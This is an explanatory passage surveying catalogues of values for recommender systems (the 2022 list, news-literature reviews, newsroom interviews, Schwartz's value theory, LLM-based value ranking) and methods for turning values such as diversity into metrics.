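Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, use the list to work out how to evaluate a recommender for everyone it affects. Their main example is music streaming, where the stakeholders include songwriters, record labels, listeners and concert venues. They start with business values such as revenue, customer loyalty and brand equity, which have no entries of their own on the 2022 list. Drawing on Stray and colleagues and other work, they then group human and societal values under four themes: usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, and public discourse and safety.

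Several values change category. Privacy moves from rights to usefulness, alongside control, because listeners may want to decide how much of their data the service receives. Enjoyment, the nearest equivalent of entertainment, moves from well-being to usefulness. Diversity joins fairness under rights because a varied selection gives less popular artists a chance to be heard.

The theme of public discourse and safety changes most. Burke and colleagues include societal benefit, tradition and history, environmental sustainability, and safety in this theme. The 2022 list put none of these under public discourse. Factual accuracy, civic engagement and tolerance are missing from all four themes, probably because the example is music, and false claims and political hostility matter less in a playlist than in a news feed. A news organisation that started with the four themes would have to add those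 values back.

Burke and colleagues do not present their version as complete either, and they think an exhaustive checklist for this kind of evaluation is infeasible. They recommend that evaluators ask each group of stakeholders what it values, turn the answers into more specific goals, and choose metrics that the same stakeholders can check. The list can be a starting point for this process, but the meaning of an entry may change a great deal as it is turned into goals and metrics.

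Community is a good example. In the 2022 appendix, its indicators are a sense of belonging to a neighbourhood and a general questionnaire about belonging. For a musician, Burke and colleagues connect the value with building an audience, and they sketch a metric for how well a recommender helps:

$$m_r = \frac{n}{|A_r|}$$

Here $A_r$ is the existing audience of artist $r$, the people who play the artist's tracks more than a set number of times in a period such as a month, and $|A_r|$ is its size. $n$ is the number of people outside that audience who were recommended one of the artist's songs and listened to all of it. To use invented figures, an artist with 200 regular listeners who reaches 50 such people scores 0.25, while a star with a million regular listeners who reaches 50,000 scores 0.05. The low score need not worry the star, because most people already know them, but it would worry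 a beginner. A high score shows that the music is reaching receptive listeners, but they may never come back.

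## Catalogues built by other methods

Stray and colleagues drew their 2022 list from published compilations, user research and expert discussion. Other teams have relied mainly on one kind of source: the research literature, the people who work with a recommender, or a psychological theory of what motivates people. Their catalogues differ from the 2022 list and from one another, largely because their sources differ.

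### Counting values in research papers

A news recommender takes over part of an editor's job, so researchers have written a good deal about the values it should uphold. For *Where are the Values?* (2024), Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, on 19 April 2022 for English-language papers with a phrase such as "news recommendation" in the title or keywords. They found 609 papers. Many dealt only with clicks or with accuracy, which in this literature means correctly predicting what a user will choose, not whether a story is true. The reviewers dropped these and some others, which left 244 papers, and kept 183 of these after reading the full texts.

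Two reviewers independently coded each paper for the values it addressed, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They identified 40 values. To group them, three authors wrote each value on a sticky note and took turns moving similar ones together, explaining each move. They kept a group only if at least two of the three supported it. They also merged some values, for example putting "censorship", "instrumentalization" and "propaganda" under "objectivity", much as Stray and colleagues had listed polarization under tolerance.

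The result was five groups. In the table, an occurrence is one paper addressing one value.

| Group | Values | Occurrences | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 12, including recency, location, democracy and objectivity | 91 | 75 |
| Standard | 4: diversity, novelty, coverage and popularity | 90 | 75 |
| Responsibility | 10, including transparency, trust, privacy, autonomy and fairness | 88 | 50 |
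| User experience | 9, including changing interests, serendipity and emotion | 81 | 66 |
| Technical | 5, including real-time capability and scalability | 15 | 13 |

The individual values are less evenly spread than these totals, which look balanced apart from the technical group. Diversity occurs 62 times, recency 39 times and autonomy only 7. Location, which usually means giving people news from nearby, occurs 19 times, more than democracy (10) and objectivity (6) combined. Bauer and colleagues suggest that some values may get less attention because they are abstract. A program can read a date or a place directly, but someone has to decide what would count as serving democracy. They also wonder whether diversity is so popular because it is fairly easy to implement. More than half of its occurrences concern variety of topic, and 19 concern variety of viewpoint.

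This kind of count shows what researchers have worked on, which may be a poor guide to what matters to readers. The reviewers use the same definition of a value as Stray and colleagues but apply it to anything a paper treats as important, so scalability and engagement both qualify as values. Well-being and community, which are prominent in the 2022 list, are not among the 40.

The review is more informative about how researchers study values. Of the 183 papers, 108 (59%) develop algorithms and 30 are conceptual. Only 5 (2.7%) use interviews, and only one of those focuses on news readers. Responsibility values are the most common group in the conceptual papers, with 19 occurrences. They occur only 16 times in the algorithmic papers, which more often address values such as freshness and variety, and where the standard, editorial and user-experience groups each occur about 40 times.

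Researchers have also seldom measured the values they built for. The papers use accuracy and related measures, such as precision and recall, 115 times. Diversity is a concern of 34 algorithmic papers, but only 11 papers in the whole sample use intra-list similarity, the most common measure of how alike the items in a list are. Some of the others may have used a rarer measure, but a good number must have proposed a way to make recommendations more diverse and then reported how well it predicted clicks. In most evaluations, 73 in all, researchers tested the algorithm offline, on records of past behaviour. No reader sees the new list in such a test, so it can't show whether anyone would notice the added variety.

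One advantage of a literature review is that other people can repeat it. Bauer and colleagues publish their search terms and criteria, whereas nobody can reconstruct how Stray and colleagues edited their long list. Bauer and colleagues' grouping of the values is less repeatable than their search, and they say that another team might have grouped the values differently.

A review also reflects the interests of whoever publishes most. Natali Helberger, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, wrote or co-wrote seven of the papers, mainly on diversity, and also co-wrote the 2022 list. When several catalogues list diversity as important, they are partly drawing on the work of the same people.

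The search took place three months before the preprint of the 2022 list appeared, so the counts exclude any work which that list prompted. Researchers have since begun to use large language models to label posts with dozens of values, including abstract ones, and to test the resulting feeds with users. That work mostly concerns social media, but because of it the shares found in 2022 may no longer describe research on recommenders as a whole.

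### Asking newspaper staff

*Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA* (Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh, 2021) reports the kind of interviews that the literature mostly lacks. In 2018 and 2019, one of the three researchers interviewed 17 people at Het Financieele Dagblad (FD), a Dutch financial daily, and Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ), a Swiss paper with broader coverage. Both newspapers were designing or redesigning their recommenders. The interviewees were seven journalists, five product managers or owners, three data scientists and two user-experience researchers.

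The interviewer first asked open questions about which values should be part of the recommender, then gave the interviewees cards with 34 values. Of these, 24 concerned the news organisation, such as objectivity and editorial autonomy, and 10 concerned the audience, such as privacy and surprise. The interviewees picked the cards they considered most important for the design and explained why. The cards had no definitions, because the researchers wanted to hear how the interviewees understood the words.

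Most interviewees agreed on seven core values: transparency, diversity, editorial autonomy, a broad information offer, personal relevance, usability and surprise. "Editorial autonomy" means the newsroom's independence, whereas "autonomy" in the 2022 list means the user's. A "broad information offer" means exposing readers to subjects they would not have chosen, which journalists saw as a large part of their job.

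Staff often agreed on the name of a value but not on what it meant, and trust is the clearest example. Data scientists thought that it came from handling readers' data responsibly, user-experience researchers from transparency, and journalists and project managers from good journalism. A newspaper could therefore put "trust" on its list with everyone's approval while its departments worked on different things. Ideas about transparency also varied, though more by individual than by profession. Some thought it enough to tell readers that a page was personalized, while others wanted to explain how the system had used a reader's data to choose an article.

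Interviewees also disagreed about how much weight values should have. Many of the technical staff saw personal relevance as the project's whole purpose, but one journalist mainly hoped that personalization would "not become too personal". Journalists cared most about keeping control over the selection, though some accepted that a recommender would take away part of that control.

Interviewees could also raise considerations that no card mentioned. A Dutch journalist recalled an investigation into misconduct by the head of a large company. The reporting was sound, but the editors worried that publication would destroy the person's career. In a printed paper, they could place such a story less prominently or leave out a large photograph. A recommender might put it at the top because readers find it very interesting. Several journalists preferred the word "fairness" to "objectivity" for what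 a recommender should respect in such cases. This is fairness to the person in the news, whereas researchers who study recommenders more often discuss fairness to users or content creators.

Many interviewees thought that some values did not belong in the algorithm. They wanted the whole organisation to protect privacy through its decisions about what data to collect, and they thought objectivity was mostly a matter for the people who write the articles. A list of values alone doesn't show these distinctions, and a team that tried to express all 34 cards as terms in a ranking score would waste a lot of effort.

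The study's main weakness is that it included no readers. Newspaper staff chose among the ten audience values on the audience's behalf, and they had professional reasons for their choices. A product owner at FD, for instance, said that the newspaper had no public role because it served "a very specific target group". Interviewees also saw inclusiveness and social cohesion as less central to the design, although people outside a newspaper might well disagree. All seven journalists worked at FD, so the study can't show whether journalists at NZZ would have said the same. Bastian and colleagues conclude that each news organisation has to work out its own core values, since even people at the same organisation interpret them differently.

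### Keeping only what can be built

*Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) came from a team at one of the news organisations in these interviews. According to Bauer and colleagues, the team looked for values that were both desirable and technically feasible to implement, and identified two. They modelled timely and fresh content as "dynamism" and surprising readers as "serendipity". They showed that a recommender could become more dynamic without losing accuracy.

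Bauer and colleagues take this as evidence that serving a value need not involve a trade-off. This is encouraging, but freshness is an easy case because people usually want recent news and are likely to click on it. The result is weak evidence about a value such as a broad information offer, which may require showing people articles they are less likely to open.

Of the two values that Lu and colleagues selected, surprise was one of the seven core values in the interviews and freshness was not, although several interviewees considered speed an inherent part of a newspaper. The team did not select editorial autonomy or transparency, which were also core values. Feasibility is a sensible criterion for a team that has to deliver something, but if every team applies it, the same few values get built each time. This seems to have happened, since recency and serendipity are among the most frequent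 values in the literature review.

### Designing metrics with an archive's experts

Another way to consult people is to ask them how to judge a recommender system. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald (2025), in *A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics*, did this for Monasterium.net, an online archive of more than 685,000 medieval charters. They chose 25 experts from over 70 candidates and divided them into five groups of five. The groups represented the archivists and librarians who look after the originals, the services that digitize and aggregate them, the people who run the platform, the researchers, teachers and students who use it, and the publishers and others who reuse the results.

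Each group met for an hour in March 2025 to discuss three topics that the team had identified as priorities in earlier work: which collections get seen, how the system should adapt to people's expertise, and transparency and trust. The researchers also read out provocative statements, such as the claim that nobody needs to understand a recommendation as long as it is relevant. They then coded the transcripts using categories from the literature and patterns they found in the discussions.

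Everyone valued relevance and attention to context, though they interpreted these differently. Their disagreements are the more useful result. They disagreed about whether every collection should be equally visible or the best documents should stand out, and about whether a simpler interface would help newcomers but hinder scholars. Some researchers wanted only the charters they had come for, while others thought they needed to be "constantly" challenged.

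Members of several groups rejected popularity as a reason to recommend anything. One participant said a document might be interesting precisely because nobody has looked at it for 150 years. A member of the platform group did see some use for popularity with new users, who don't yet know what the archive contains. Popularity is one of the standard values in the news review, so a goal in one domain can be a fault in another.

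Another problem, which few designers of commercial feeds have to consider, is that the archive's contents reflect what earlier scholars chose to collect and describe. One participant warned that recommendations based on them would perpetuate the interests of scholars from the 19th and early 20th centuries. Treating every document in the database equally would not solve this, because the selection happened long before anyone built the database.

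The team noticed that participants kept referring to stages of research, and it organised eight proposed metrics around four of them.

- For discovery, one metric would assess whether a sequence of recommendations forms a coherent path, and another how evenly recommendations are spread over collections, periods and types of document.
- For interaction, the metrics concern how well the system adapts to a researcher's changing questions and whether the user's controls actually improve the results.
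- For integration, when a researcher brings documents together, one metric would adjust relevance for gaps in the catalogue data, so that well-described collections do not win by default. Another would assess whether the system helps people see connections between documents.
- For impact, the metrics concern whether recommended documents end up in publications or teaching, and how well the system balances the priorities of the different groups.

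These are ideas for metrics, and none has a formula yet. Some would be slow to produce results, because a historian may take years to publish anything based on a charter. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues say they still have to test whether the metrics correspond to what the stakeholders want. They also say that their sample underrepresents non-expert users, and that many participants had several roles, which makes it harder to attribute a view to one group. The method has stakeholders discuss measurement from the start, which is an advantage, but the results are closely tied to one kind of institution. "Collection representation" makes sense for a museum or a library, but a video platform would have to start over with its own stakeholders.

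### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz wanted to find a set of basic values that people in all societies would recognize, and did not have recommenders in mind. He defined these values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as "guiding principles in the life of a person or group". *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Schwartz's theory developed. The first version, from 1992, had 10 values and used a 56-item questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. In 2012 Schwartz and others divided the values more finely, into 19, with a 57-item questionnaire and 6,059 participants in 10 countries.

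The 19 values belong to four broad groups.

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-directed thought; self-directed action; stimulation (excitement and novelty); hedonism (pleasure) |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement; dominance (power over others); resources (wealth); face (reputation) |
| Conservation | Personal security; societal security; tradition; rule conformity; interpersonal conformity (not upsetting people); humility |
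| Self-transcendence | Caring (devotion to the people one is close to); dependability; universal concern (equality and justice for everyone); preservation of nature; tolerance |

Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values have similar motives behind them, so someone who seeks achievement may well seek dominance too. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence, because pursuing one's own success can get in the way of caring for others, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which the boundaries between neighbours are partly a matter of convention. The refined theory could therefore go from 10 values to 19 by dividing the same circle into narrower slices.

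The arrangement is also a prediction. If the circle is right, people who give a high priority to one value should tend to give a high priority to its neighbours and a lower one to its opposites, and researchers can check this against questionnaires. Nothing in the 2022 list is open to a test of this kind, because its authors make no claim about how community relates to, say, accountability. (Whether the circle holds in every culture is a separate question.)

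In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) give two reasons for preferring a structure like this to an assembled list. First, a feed can't put everything at the top, so a designer needs to know which values are likely to compete. Second, no list will ever be complete. They mention a project that produced more than 200,000 values, rights and duties. They would rather cover the main dimensions along which values differ and treat more specific values as special cases.

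The second reason works better for personal values than for the rest of the 2022 list. A post about volunteering fits under caring or universal concern. But accountability, transparency and control over the recommender are properties of a company or its software, and a theory of what motivates individuals has no obvious place for them. A platform could cover the whole circle and still keep its ranking method secret.

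### From the circle to a feed

To use the theory, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave a large language model, GPT-4o, definitions of the 19 values and two worked examples, and asked it to rate how strongly a post on X supports each value, from 0 to 6. They asked for all 19 ratings at once because the theory treats the values as related. The score of post $i$ is then

$$s_i = \sum_{v=1}^{19} w_v\, r_{i,v}$$

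Here $r_{i,v}$ is the rating of post $i$ for value $v$, and $w_v$ is a weight between −1 and 1 that reflects how much of that value the user wants to see. The weights can come from a questionnaire about the user's priorities or from sliders that the user sets.

Suppose an athlete posts a message of thanks to a former teacher, and the model rates it 5 for achievement, 4 for caring and 0 for everything else (these ratings are invented). For a user who weights achievement at 0.5 and caring at 1, the post scores 2.5 + 4 = 6.5. Another user also weights caring at 1 but is tired of success stories and sets achievement to −1. For this user, the post scores −5 + 4 = −1 and ranks below posts that express no values, which score 0.

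The circle may help users understand the sliders, but it isn't used in this sum. The formula treats the 19 values as separate terms, so users can give the highest weight to two opposites. This may be reasonable, because the circle describes conflicts between motives in people's lives, and a single post can easily express both achievement and caring. But the ranking doesn't yet include the main advantage claimed for the theory, its account of trade-offs. The authors accept that simple weights cannot capture every interaction between values, and present them as a starting point that users can understand.

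Two other details weaken the link between the feed and the tested theory. A rating of 0 can mean that a post has nothing to do with a value or that it contradicts the value, so a post that mocks tradition gets the same tradition score as a weather report. The researchers also gave most of the values friendlier names for the sliders. "Self-enhancement" became "Personal Growth" and "interpersonal conformity" became "Respect". Many people would not expect "Personal Growth" to cover power and wealth, although definitions accompanied the individual values. In the 2022 list, "personal growth" appears beside self-actualization.

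Still, the method has a visible effect: in 76.1% of trials, participants could tell which of two feeds ranked posts by a named value.

### Assembling a library

By contrast, Kolluri and colleagues combined six systems of values into Alexandria, a library of 78 values. They wanted to show that their procedure could incorporate any list, not to find the best one. The six were the 2022 list, Maslow's hierarchy of needs, the Reddit taxonomy, Milton Rokeach's 1973 survey of values, Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture, and a set of values from a study of Weibo, a Chinese social network.

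Besides values that a single post can't express, the team removed those that depend heavily on the individual, such as "Personal Preferences", because ordinary personalization already deals with them. Two members did this independently and then settled their differences. Next the team rewrote the definitions so they made sense outside their original setting. For example, "Caring for Others" came from research on how tourist boards communicate with the public on Weibo, and its definition referred to the boards' posts. The team cut that reference and kept the part about concern for other people's health and happiness.

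They then checked the language model's labels for 12 of the values, two from each system, against the judgements of five people per post. The labels matched those judgements on whether a value was present 81.2% of the time. Finally, they merged values that often appeared in the same posts by keeping whichever came first and dropping the other. The surviving names and definitions therefore depend partly on the order the team happened to put the lists in.

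More than 97% of the posts that the team labelled expressed at least one value in the library. The library also includes things that matter on social media but have no place in a theory of basic human motives, such as humour and the quality of content. Some entries, such as "Spam, Reposts, Bots", are hard to call values in any sense, and the team worries that the library could turn into a set of topic filters. Some participants still asked for values it did not have, including the accumulation of wealth, which Schwartz's circle includes under resources.

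Their experiment also suggests that a catalogue influences the preferences people express with it. Participants who had only one of the six systems, which included equality, gave that value an average weight of 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among those with the full library, the average was 0.07. The researchers' explanation is that participants with the full library may have cared about equality just as much but expressed it through more specific values, such as tolerance and compassion. Either way, a platform that offered only the shorter list would have concluded that its users wanted much more equality in their feeds than if it had offered the full library.

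### Whether people see the same values in a post

Both approaches depend on labels, which are useful only if people would agree with them. To measure that agreement, Epstein and colleagues collected 5,211 posts from the X feeds of American users and asked 1,079 other Americans to rate 30 posts each for Schwartz's 19 values, again from 0 to 6. Participants were first briefly trained in what the values mean, and those who did badly on a test could not continue.

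For each post, the researchers compared pairs of raters by Spearman rank correlation, which measures how similarly two people order the 19 values. It is 1 if the orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.201.

That is low, but the paper explains that the measure is harsh. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0. If one person sees a trace of humility in a post, another sees a trace of tradition, and neither sees anything else, they agree on 17 of the 19 values but their correlation is about −0.05. If neither sees any values, they agree completely, but the correlation is undefined and the pair is excluded. The figure is therefore better for comparing methods than for measuring how much people agree.

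Raters sometimes disagreed about which values a post expressed without any of them being mistaken. All the raters of a post about invisible disabilities thought that it strongly expressed universal concern and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from a person's appearance. In a post about a solar storm, one rater saw kindness in passing on the warning, and another saw the beauty of nature. A third post was about an athlete who thanked a teacher. One rater thought it was about gratitude to those who help us, and another thought it was about the athlete's success.

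Individual raters differed most from the group on humility, caring and dependability, and least on personal security, dominance and resources. The last three had very low average ratings, so raters may mostly have agreed that they were absent. The small differences therefore do not show that these values are easier to recognize.

Part of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and self-directed thought, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. A training session is unlikely to remove this difference.

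Without special training for the task, GPT-4o did worse than people, with an average correlation of 0.165 with individual raters. Fine-tuning it on posts that people had largely agreed about raised this to 0.294. The researchers then added each rater's answers to 25 questions about the values in particular posts, chosen because earlier participants had disagreed about them. This raised the correlation to 0.334, so people agreed with the personalized predictions more than with one another.

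Disagreement between raters complicates the evidence for value-based feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues checked their labels against much of the same data and found that the model's ratings were typically closer to the average human rating than an individual's were, with an average error of 0.95 against 1.07. That is a good result, but each feed serves one person, who may disagree with the average. A user who asks for more humility may get posts that most people would consider humble and find little humility in them. The raters were all American and the posts all came from X, so the amount of disagreement could differ elsewhere.

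### The catalogues compared

The sizes in the table are only roughly comparable, because the teams differed on what counts as one value. Even counts of the same list differ. The 2022 list has 32 values in its summary table, but Kolluri and colleagues count 30 and Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues count 36. The last column matters more than the sizes. Schwartz's theory draws on answers from by far the most people, but the questions were about their lives, not about what a recommender should do.

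| Catalogue | Source | Size | Domain | People consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Four compilations, a workshop and submitted literature | 32 values in 6 themes | Recommenders in general | About 40 people from Partnership on AI's member organisations, almost all in the US |
| Bauer and colleagues | 183 research papers | 40 values in 5 groups | News | None directly |
| Bastian and colleagues | Interviews with value cards | 34 cards, 7 core values | Two newspapers | 17 staff members, no readers |
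| Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues | Focus groups | 8 directions for metrics | Digital archives | 25 experts in 5 stakeholder groups |
| Schwartz's refined theory | Psychological theory and questionnaires | 19 values in 4 groups | Life in general | 6,059 people in 10 countries |
| Kolluri and colleagues | Six existing value systems | 78 values | Posts on X | None for the selection; 269 users tried the result |

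## Turning a value into a metric, with diversity and fairness as examples

A catalogue of values can prompt a team to consider diversity or fairness, but the team must then express the value as a number that a ranking system can use. Stray and colleagues describe a seven-step process by which a large company might add a value to an existing recommender. They drew on public material and their own experience at several platforms, because companies publish little about how they do this. The process begins after someone has decided that a value deserves priority, and Stray and colleagues do not specify how to make that decision.

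Their example is a news recommender meant to make readers more tolerant by helping them understand several political perspectives. This assumes that readers currently see too little variety and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. The authors consider the evidence for both assumptions mixed.

### The seven steps

1. The team researches what could go wrong. It studies earlier attempts to create tolerance by exposing people to other views, including the failures, and tries the idea out on users. Some people may react to opposing views by rejecting them.
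2. It develops a metric. Here the team settles on "productive" diversity, meaning disagreement that is ultimately constructive. It asks human raters whether sets of articles contain constructive contributions from several perspectives, and trains a model on their answers so that it can judge new sets.
3. It compares product designs, such as a change to the page around the recommender or to the ranking itself. In the example, the team chooses to change the ranking.
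4. Engineers build the model's predictions into the ranking. This is difficult because diversity is a property of the whole slate, and there are about 2 × 10²⁰ ways to choose ten articles from 500, so no system can score every possible slate.
5. The team tests the change on past data and then in an A/B test, in which a small random group of users gets the new version. If engagement or some other metric falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the extra diversity is worth it.
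6. The team sets guardrails so that later product changes do not undo the gain.
7. It monitors the system. It watches for bugs and changes in user behaviour, checks with surveys or raters that the model still recognizes productive diversity, and studies whether readers have become more tolerant.

Most of this work concerns the articles the system shows. Tolerance, the reason for the change, comes up only in the early user studies and the final monitoring. A company could therefore meet its diversity target for years even if one of the two original assumptions was false. To find out, it would have to measure something like affective polarization, which is how much people dislike their political opponents.

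Such effects may also be slow. Stray and colleagues note that users can take three to six months to adapt fully to a change in a recommender, so a short A/B test could miss much of the effect. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), about building POPROX, a research platform that sends people personalized news, reports that there is almost no published work on how long a change takes to have an effect or how long the effect lasts.

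### Behaviour, surveys and human ratings

The metric in the example came from human raters. Stray and colleagues distinguish this source of data from two others, behaviour and surveys.

Data on behaviour is usually plentiful but hard to interpret. The time people spend on an article depends partly on whether it was the first one they clicked in a list. If older people read more slowly, a metric based on reading time will overestimate how satisfied they are. Behaviour data can also be scarce, because many people who get a news email read the headlines and click on nothing. Clicks can't show whether those readers are satisfied, which is partly why the POPROX team uses surveys.

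Surveys can address a value more directly. Facebook has asked people whether individual posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks users to evaluate earlier recommendations. But a platform can only interrupt people so often, and the wording of a question affects the answers. People also tend to give answers they think others will approve of.

Human ratings can come from paid raters, from users who report a post, or from professionals. Editors at Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, rate each story for importance, public service value and how long it will stay relevant. Editors' ratings let a newsroom use its own judgement in the ranking, but human ratings are expensive and raters often disagree. Some labelling work may harm raters' mental health.

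In Hendrix's interview, Stray described how companies train a model to predict survey answers, which combines the scale of behavioural data with the directness of surveys. Stray and colleagues regard this as an emerging way to align recommenders with human values, and say it is common in industry but little discussed.

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) describes a way to correct for this in a survey placed in a video feed, with options such as "I like it" and "I don't like it". A model predicts the probability $p$ that a user who sees the survey will answer it, and the system weights each answer by $1/p$.

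Suppose 1,000 frequent users and 1,000 occasional users see the survey about a video. Of the frequent users, 200 answer and 160 like it. Of the occasional users, 50 answer and 20 like it. The raw result is 180 out of 250, or 72%. The correction gives each frequent user's answer a weight of 5 and each occasional user's a weight of 20, which lowers the estimate to 60%. This works if the model has the information that explains who answers. If people skip the survey because they hated the video, the estimate will still be too high.

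*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) cites several studies to support the view that questionnaires reflect users' true preferences better than behaviour does. This is plausible but hard to prove, because researchers usually learn people's true preferences by asking them. Stray and colleagues warn that a company that predicts questionnaire answers has to keep comparing its predictions with real answers, in case the two diverge.

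### Testing a measure

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Stray and colleagues list several more specific tests for it, most of them from work by Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach on measurement in computational systems.

Suppose a team proposes to measure productive diversity by counting the topics in a slate. This measure lacks face validity, meaning it isn't plausible, because articles on four topics can all express the same opinion. Counting political viewpoints is more plausible, but it may lack content validity, meaning it leaves out part of the concept, because two viewpoints expressed as insults are not constructive.

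The model trained on raters' judgements could cover both parts. The team would check its convergent validity by testing whether its scores agree with an accepted measure, and its discriminant validity by testing whether they capture something other metrics do not. If the scores rose and fell with article length, for example, the model might have learned to recognize long articles.

A measure must also be reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. Researchers test this by measuring twice, comparing different raters' scores, or asking the same question in different words. A perfectly reliable measure can still be invalid, as article length would be here.

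Legitimacy is separate from accuracy, because the people affected by an accurate metric may still not accept it. Two metrics may track an outcome equally well, but stakeholders may trust only one of them, perhaps because they know how it works or because an outside auditor has checked it. Some projects let stakeholders help design the measure. For example, the organisers of a service that delivers surplus food from supermarkets worked with representatives of the groups involved to design the ranking function that decided which volunteer drivers and food banks were matched with each donation. Few large platforms have tried anything like this, and product teams typically choose the metrics themselves.

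### Goodhart's law

Few metrics capture all of a value, so most are proxies. A proxy may describe a system well enough but still fail when people use it to make decisions. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stray and colleagues give the example of exams. Test scores show something about what students know, but if schools use them to decide who moves up a year, teachers start to teach to the test, and the scores become a less reliable measure of what students know.

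This can happen in several ways, some of which don't require anyone to change their behaviour. For example, if 10 of 1,000 possible slates are productively diverse, a model might recognize all 10 but also wrongly approve 1% of the rest, or about 10 more. The model classifies 99% of the slates correctly, but if a recommender shows only the slates it approves, about half of them won't be productively diverse. Ranking makes this kind of error more common, because it selects the items with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake.

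People may then adapt to the metric. If publishers learn that the model gives higher scores to articles with several perspectives, they can add a token quotation from the other side to every article, which raises the scores without telling readers anything new. Clickbait developed in much the same way when clicks were the target. Stray and colleagues recommend identifying what a metric leaves out and monitoring that gap over time, because a team can't prevent this adaptation by choosing a better proxy once.

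### Diversity as distance

In industry, companies have mostly studied diversity because it tends to make users more satisfied and more engaged, at least up to a point. The usual measure suits that purpose. Intra-list diversity is the average distance between the items in a slate:

$$\mathrm{ILD} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(i,j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items and $d(i,j)$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, from 0 for items that are the same to 1 for items that are completely different. The fraction in front divides the sum by the number of pairs. (Intra-list similarity, the most common measure of this kind in Bauer and colleagues' review, is the reverse.)

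The formula does not define the distance between two articles. Suppose a slate has four invented articles, on a tax reform, a football final, a heatwave and a film festival, all from the same political viewpoint. Its diversity is 1 if distance means a difference in topic, because all six pairs of articles differ, and 0 if distance means a difference in viewpoint, because none do.

The second slate has four articles on the tax reform, two from supporters and two from opponents. Its topic diversity is 0. Four of the six pairs of articles have opposing viewpoints, so its viewpoint diversity is 4/6, or 0.67, the maximum for four articles with two viewpoints. An editor who wants readers to understand the argument about taxes would choose this slate over the first, which an engineer who measures topics would prefer.

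In practice, engineers often measure diversity by comparing the words of articles rather than their topics or viewpoints, so the scores don't show whether a reader saw more than one side of an issue. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) did this in *RADio* with Microsoft News data from October and November 2019. Four neural recommenders scored between 0.984 and 0.990, almost the maximum, because two articles seldom share much vocabulary. A simple system that recommended the most popular articles scored 0.918. The researchers suspect that these were often sports and lifestyle stories with similar wording.

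### Four ideas of democracy

Sanne Vrijenhoek and Natali Helberger, who both worked on the 2022 list, belong to a group that starts by asking what diversity is for. Helberger had argued that a diverse news recommender should help people play their part in a democracy, and that theories of democracy disagree about what that part is. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) turned four of these theories into requirements.

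In the liberal model, people know best what they need, and a recommender should help them follow their own interests. It should show them news about major issues, especially around elections, but it's fine if they mostly read celebrity news and watch cat videos. In the participatory model, citizens have more responsibilities. A recommender should make sure everyone hears about the same important topics, in articles that suit their reading level, and should reflect the range of opinion in society.

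A deliberative recommender gives different opinions equal space and favors content with a calm, rational tone, so that people can work towards agreement. Critics of this ideal think its emphasis on politeness hides inequality. A critical recommender therefore promotes marginalized voices and allows anger and provocation.

The researchers proposed five measures. Calibration compares the recommendations with what the user has read before, by topic or by the complexity of the writing. Fragmentation compares the news events that different users see. Activation measures how emotional the articles are, representation measures the mix of opinions, and alternative voices measures the presence of people from minority groups. The table shows the 2024 paper's expectations under each model, with a dash where there is none.

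| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: match with the topics a user has read about | Close | Loose | – | – |
| Calibration: match with the user's reading level | Close | Close | – | – |
| Fragmentation: differences between the events that users see | Large | Small | Small | – |
| Activation: emotion in the articles | – | Moderate | Little | Strong |
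| Representation: mix of opinions | – | In proportion to the supply | Equal shares | The supply reversed |
| Alternative voices: presence of minorities | – | Moderate | – | Strong |

The liberal and participatory models require opposite results on fragmentation, so no single score could meet both requirements. Vrijenhoek and colleagues consider none of the models better than the others and expect each news organisation to choose among them according to its mission.

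### Diversity as divergence from a target

The original measures used different scales, and most ignored the order of the articles. RADio puts all five into the same form, which compares the distribution of what the system recommends, $Q$, with a reference distribution, $P$, such as the supply of articles, the user's reading history or another user's recommendations.

Because people are less likely to notice articles further down, an article at rank $r$ counts for $1/r$. RADio then calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions:

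$$D(P,Q) = \sqrt{H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}}, \qquad H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)$$

$H$ is the entropy of a distribution, which is high when the distribution is evenly spread across categories and 0 when everything falls into one. The distance is 0 when $P$ and $Q$ are the same, because mixing them changes nothing, and 1 when they have no category in common.

In another invented case, 75% of the available articles support a reform and 25% oppose it, and a slate has two supporting articles followed by two opposing ones. The slate is evenly balanced if each article counts equally. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the supporting articles get 1.5 out of 2.08, or 72% of the attention.

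The same slate can be rated anywhere from nearly ideal to poor, depending on which theory of democracy sets the target. A participatory recommender aims to match the supply, and the slate's distance from that target is only 0.03. A deliberative one aims for an equal split, and the distance is 0.19. A critical one aims for the reverse of the supply, 25% to 75%, and the distance is 0.41.

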